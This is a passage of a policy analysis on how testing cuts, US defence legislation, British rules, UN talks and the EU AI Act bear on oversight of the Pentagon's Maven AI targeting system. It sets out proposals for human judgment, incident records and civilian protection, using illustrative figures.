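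The other side has equally old examples. Army officials allegedly misled Congress in the 1980s about the performance of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Congress responded by putting the independent test office in charge of live-fire tests. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are harder for either side to use. Tests had revealed the fault for years, so the Army had already been through the delay of testing, but it didn't act on the results.

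Neither side has good evidence about AI updates. The relevant comparison is between using a new model today and using the same model two months later, not between AI and no AI. In the invented figures below, the old model leads to 10 wrongful strikes a month. The update reduces this to 8 if it works, but it has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that raises the number to 40. Testing takes two months and always finds the fault. Whenever anyone finds it, the military goes back to the old model.

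| Policy | Wrongful strikes in six months if the update works | If the update is faulty | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once; nobody finds the fault | 48 | 240 | 67 |
| Deploy at once; somebody finds the fault in two weeks | 48 | 75 | 51 |
| Test for two months first | 52 | 60 | 53 |

Deploying at once is the worst policy if the fault goes unnoticed, but slightly better than the alternatives if somebody finds it within two weeks. The figures leave out any soldiers the new model would have saved, which would strengthen the case for speed, and they leave out the option of a shorter test. Still, the argument for fast deployment depends on having monitors and investigators who can find faults quickly, and a working way to restore the old version. Courtney observes that the monthly reports required by Hegseth focus on new capabilities, not on fielded ones whose performance is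 slipping.

A military can test throughout development instead of once at the end. In one review, the US Government Accountability Office recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

### Fewer testers and investigators

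The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the staff who would find faults early or late. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the operational test office. He said the office performed redundant and non-essential functions and slowed delivery of the best systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Some duplication is plausible, since the services run their own tests. But in October 2025 the Office of Senator Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a letter complaining that he had refused to give Congress any analysis justifying the cuts.

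GAO's staffing table shows 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Other estimates of the cut are higher, perhaps because they include different groups of staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, while Defense News puts the staff cut at 74 per cent. The land warfare team shrank from 19 posts to 5, but the cybersecurity assessment team has recovered to 9 of its original 10. The table lists no separate team for AI.

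The office also reduced its workload from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there are now about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 3.0. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, or ones outside their expertise. An interruption to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

Fast-track programmes may get the least attention. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's accelerated "middle tier" route. It had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Some of its staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

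The two houses of Congress earlier agreed to give Pentagon testing $336 million, apparently for fiscal 2026, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. This was about $18 million more than the White House had requested, and lawmakers also expressed concern about the staff cuts. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked to cut its testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), while a Senate committee proposed giving the office new duties for testing AI.

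Appropriators in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) seem to have accepted most of that reduction. Their June draft gives operational testing about $127 million, 62 per cent below the earlier $336 million. Of the roughly $220 billion the draft provides for the Pentagon's research and development, independent oversight of testing would get about 58 cents per $1,000. The services' own test budgets are separate and much larger.

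The office's funding for 2027 was still unsettled on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a stopgap proposal from that day, would extend existing funding until 19 March 2027. It includes full-year funding for military construction but not for the rest of the Pentagon.

The public can now see less of the office's work. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed links to its annual reports, including old ones, although the law requires it to publish them online. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. This fear is reasonable because a model could search decades of documents for patterns. But the watchdog group POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the Pentagon's website, where anyone with the addresses could open them. An adversary could also have copied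 the older reports years ago.

Congress may reverse some of this. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence policy bill on 8 December. The House text of the same date, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the "availability of annual reports" and on the test office's deputy directors, whose posts the reorganisation eliminated.

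Cuts to civilian-protection staff appear to be deeper. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent in early 2026. He also reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties at CENTCOM from ten people to one. If one in 50 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran led to a report of civilian harm, there would be 260 reports. If each report took two working days to assess, ten people would finish in about ten weeks, but one person would need two years, by which time the military might have replaced the AI model several times.

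### Britain's rules on dependable AI

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Unlike DoD Directive 3000.09, it covers the ministry's use of AI in general, including software that recommends targets.

JSP 936 turns the UK Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI into procedures. Major parts of the organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, teams must assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive covers a system's whole life, from planning to use, so teams can't treat testing as finished at delivery. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to review new weapons.

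In the update example, the British rules would give the military a clearer reason to reconsider the system after the March and April changes, because they apply whether or not the recognition model is part of a weapon. They would not settle how much retesting is enough. A team could decide in good faith that a new screen layout was too minor to matter, and miss its effect on reviewers.

Like its American counterparts, JSP 936 is internal policy. The ministry writes the rules, applies them to itself and can change them without a vote in Parliament. There is little public evidence of how it has applied them. Without revealing secrets, the ministry could publish how many AI projects it has assessed at each level of risk and how many it has delayed, changed or stopped as a result.

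## What legislatures and international bodies require

A legislature can put a defence ministry's internal rules into law, so no minister can drop them without a vote. The US Congress has done this for only a few of the rules on military AI, but in 2026 a Senate committee proposed going much further. International bodies have mostly produced declarations and plans for more talks.

### What US law already requires

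Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. Many promote the adoption of AI. The provisions on oversight mostly require the Pentagon to write rules and let it decide their content.

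Section 1533 matters most for Maven. By June 2027, a team under the chief digital and AI officer must develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. If it installs new models as quickly as Hegseth wants, Maven could go through several before its first assessment. Congress set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since standards written into law soon go out of date, but they wanted more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures".

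Maven clearly counts as a major system, because the definition requires only 500 users a year. A specialised targeting tool might have too few users to count. If 24 cells of 20 people each used one, it would have only 480 users, although each cell might propose hundreds of targets a day. The definition also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing.

Another section creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI, including AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027 and must include safeguards to keep "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that it existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it.

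The act also requires a security framework to protect AI systems and their suppliers against threats such as tampering and corrupted training data. The Pentagon must weigh these risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth's strategy already favours speed, so Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress may have to press for a serious comparison of the two.

### The Senate committee's proposal

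In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed framework for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the framework to the Anthropic dispute. It comes largely from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the framework largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

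The bill stalled on 14 July, when the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text that draws on both, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. It is not yet clear which parts of the AI framework survived, so it is safest to treat all of it as a committee proposal. One related Senate section, on an alternative testing route for some programmes, does appear in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

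### What the framework would change for Maven

Most of the framework would matter for Maven only if Maven is a system it covers. The official title of the Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, refers to autonomous weapons and also to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could well include targeting software. But the framework also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, whose title mentions only autonomous weapons.

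The central rule would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon's design to "allow" people to use such judgment. A Maven screen with an approval button might satisfy the directive, but the Pentagon could hardly claim to meet the proposed rule if officers approved targets every 72 seconds without looking at the evidence. The rule would still lack a precise test for what counts as "appropriate", which is its weak point.

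The framework adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes this requirement to Kelly. The requirement would make it harder for an officer to blame the software, but it could also make that officer a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's failures, unless the other requirements gave them real control.

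The new rule would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. Maven's users can already switch off a recognition model, so the rule would change more if "intervention" included withdrawing the labels and nominations that a faulty model had already produced. Unlike taking manual control of a gun, taking manual control of Maven would require a unit to have enough trained people to continue targeting without the software. A unit without them would be reluctant to turn the software off during a battle.

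Systems would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. For Maven, this could include a warning when the recognition model's identifications differed from analysts' more often than usual, so that the unit did not have to wait for someone to notice.

The requirement to keep records of "target selection data and logic" would probably improve Maven the most. CENTCOM could not establish whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If Maven processed 5,000 targets a day and saved 200 megabytes for each, it would need one terabyte a day, a small amount for a military that stores drone video.

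Recording the "logic" is harder, because nobody can write down a neural network's reasons as a short list. A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so it can't replace such a list. A better record would include the inputs, settings and exact model version so that investigators could rerun the case. The rule would need to cover both the software's choice and the officer's review.

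The testing rules would require proof that a system works in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. Much of this is already Pentagon policy, but making it law would prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving it. The operational test office would be responsible for this work, but it has lost much of its staff, so the rules could achieve little without more money.

An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose Maven nominates 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 16. The unit would immediately know of 16 near misses it could learn from, compared with only 4 wrongful strikes. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of safety. If reviewers became complacent and caught only 8 of the 20, near misses would fall by half while wrongful strikes tripled to 12. The Pentagon would therefore need to plant test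 errors or check a sample of strikes to interpret the reports. It would also have to connect the repository to the target database, or a warning could be lost, as the 2019 note about the school in Minab was.

The framework would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would change little about Maven's current work. AI could still analyse a suspected attack, or help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. A president who launched missiles because of a false AI warning would not violate the ban, because the president would have made the decision.

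Finally, Bloomberg Law reports a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. This resembles Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance of Americans, but would bind the Pentagon no matter which company's model it used. The Arms Control Association considers it less specific than the protections that other Democratic senators proposed.

The House committee's draft would instead give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The update would have to include a procedure for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. It would also extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine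 that this would be a "big change".

The House draft would address the directive's main gap more directly than the Senate framework, but it would let the Pentagon write most of the rules. The Senate's rules are much better, but their scope is less certain. A law that applied the Senate's requirements on records and intervention to everything the House draft covers would improve oversight of Maven more than either bill alone.

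### Gaps in definitions and civilian protection

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, uses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which must be able to "select and engage" targets. Another bill before the U.S. Congress covers weapons that identify, select or engage targets. Software that labels a truck as military identifies a target but never engages one, so it could fall only under the second definition, and only if it counts as part of a weapon system.

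Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills behind the framework and finds that none fully defines meaningful human control. Kelly's bill comes closest because it requires commanders or operators to understand, through training and suitable design, the situation in which they use a weapon. But the bills don't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, or which steps before final approval need human judgment.

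The bills also contain little on how training should deal with automation bias, but a separate bill by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills. The committee bill has a section on the same subject, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Another section covers sourcing requirements for AI outputs, which might help an officer trace a summary back to the original reports.

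Civilian protection is the more serious gap. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's testing rule mentions adaptive enemies but not civilians. A system could pass by finding hidden tanks even if it regularly failed to detect families in the houses next to them. Just Security recommends testing whether targeting software recognises civilians, protected buildings and normal patterns of civilian life. It also recommends that the Pentagon connect AI to its existing procedures for preventing and investigating civilian harm, and rebuild the staff who carry them out.

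Some individual bills seem to go further than the framework. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, whichever purchasing route a programme uses. Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require the Pentagon to show that an AI system used to apply force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Maven would have failed that standard in its early tests, when human analysts were more accurate than it was.

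Slotkin's standard is a good start, but software could meet it and still mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones than analysts do, like the hypothetical update that misread water tankers. The standard would protect civilians better if it applied separately to that kind of error.

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also argues for strong safeguards in the 2027 act. Congress has reason to be cautious about detail, since it is slow to correct a bad technical rule. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict provisions could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to reconsider them. But a safeguard could then lapse because of an unrelated political dispute of the kind that can delay any defence bill.

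### What Congress can find out

Congress has gradually added reporting duties on autonomous weapons. Since the defence authorization act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review, including the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration.

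If the Pentagon had waived a review on the first day of the war with Iran, it could lawfully have waited until the thirtieth day to tell Congress. At the campaign's average pace, US forces would by then have struck about 10,000 of the 13,000 targets. The Pentagon also does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The Senate framework does not mention waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use them under it.

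The directive doesn't treat Maven, a decision-support system, as a weapon, so Maven needs no waiver and changes to it wouldn't trigger any of these notices to Congress. Even a new model that nominated twice as many targets wouldn't trigger one.

The waiver notices must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. Members of Congress can read the annex, but they can't discuss it publicly or ask most outside experts whether its claims make sense. The committees that receive the notices don't have to publish them.

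Congress depends heavily on the Pentagon for the facts as well. If nobody records whether AI nominated a target, no committee can find out. But Congress can call witnesses or withhold money, and its Government Accountability Office can examine programmes directly. One section of the Senate committee's bill would withhold funds until the Pentagon reported on and revised its rules for buying software.

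This kind of pressure may be necessary, since *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. But withholding money from Maven during a war would be politically difficult, so Congress is more likely to restrict travel budgets or office funds. It would get more useful information by requiring regular reports of a few figures for each major targeting system: the number of targets the AI nominated, the share that people rejected, the median review time and the number of confirmed errors.

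### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The members did not decide whether the text would be legally binding.

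A new protocol to the convention enters into force six months after 20 states accept it, and binds only the states that do. If the experts finished in November 2028 and 20 states accepted the protocol immediately, it would enter into force around May 2029.

The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. It has long argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that states should share good practice instead of writing a treaty. Russia also resists binding rules and considers existing law sufficient. Both countries are developing autonomous weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding new restrictions. India has called a treaty premature, and Israel has stressed that autonomy might make weapons more precise.

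China supports a ban in principle but has defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 paper for the talks describes weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little under the ban.

More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, favour a binding treaty. They worry about machines making decisions to kill, and about cheap autonomous weapons spreading to more armies and armed groups. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and to limit the rest.

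The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate stronger rules outside it, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and rules on autonomous weapons would have much less effect if the countries that build the most advanced weapons did not join.

The talks also concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. That scope would probably exclude Maven, because an officer approves its targets. A state might exempt a connected system from the rules by adding an approval button, however little time the officer had to use it. The experts could prevent this by defining what human involvement must include, such as enough time and information to reject a target.

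### Rules for military AI beyond weapons

A separate United Nations process covers decision support. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution invited governments and others to submit their views, and the ICRC's warning about human rubber stamps was among the submissions. A later resolution arranged informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Russia objects to a second forum and wants to keep the discussion in the group on autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and states have not agreed that the process should produce a treaty.

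Political declarations cover more uses of AI but impose weaker requirements. In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. It explicitly includes decision-support systems. Its signatories promise to test military AI throughout its life, train staff to avoid automation bias, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Each government decides for itself whether it has kept these promises.

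Support for such declarations may be weakening. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles on military AI, according to Reuters. The United States and China did not, though they had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's ban would make the American side of that commitment law.

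The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The act's preamble also cites international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

The exemption depends on the use as well as the product. If an army and a police force buy the same image-recognition software, the act can apply to the police force's use but not the army's. A company that also sells a general-purpose model commercially in the EU still has to meet the act's requirements for that model. Some of the documents it produces to comply could help a defence ministry, but they would not show how well the model recognises trucks in a war.

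| Instrument | Who is bound | Does it cover decision support? | Who verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon | Yes for assessments of major AI systems; no for waiver notices | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
| Senate committee framework (proposal) | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Probably in part | The Pentagon's test office and reviewers |
| House committee draft (proposal) | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Yes, for mission planning and target selection | Mostly the Pentagon |
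| Planned Geneva rules | Undecided | Probably not, if a person approves each target | Undecided |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Nobody | Yes | Nobody |
| US-led political declaration | Nobody legally; signatories make a political promise | Yes | Each signatory |
| EU AI Act | Companies and civilian users, but not exclusively military uses | Not for military use | National authorities and the European Commission, for civilian use |

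Verification would be difficult even if states agreed on strict rules. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether a Patriot battery is in automatic mode or an officer is considering each target. A software update could also remove an approval step the day after an inspection. Records of target selection would be the best evidence, but few governments would show these to a rival because the records would reveal what their own sensors can and can't detect.

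As a less sensitive first step, states could let foreign observers at a joint exercise watch their officers review a list of targets that includes some planted errors, and count how many of the errors the officers reject. The results would not prove how an army behaves in war. But if its officers approved nearly every target while being observed, the army would have trouble claiming that its human checks were strict.
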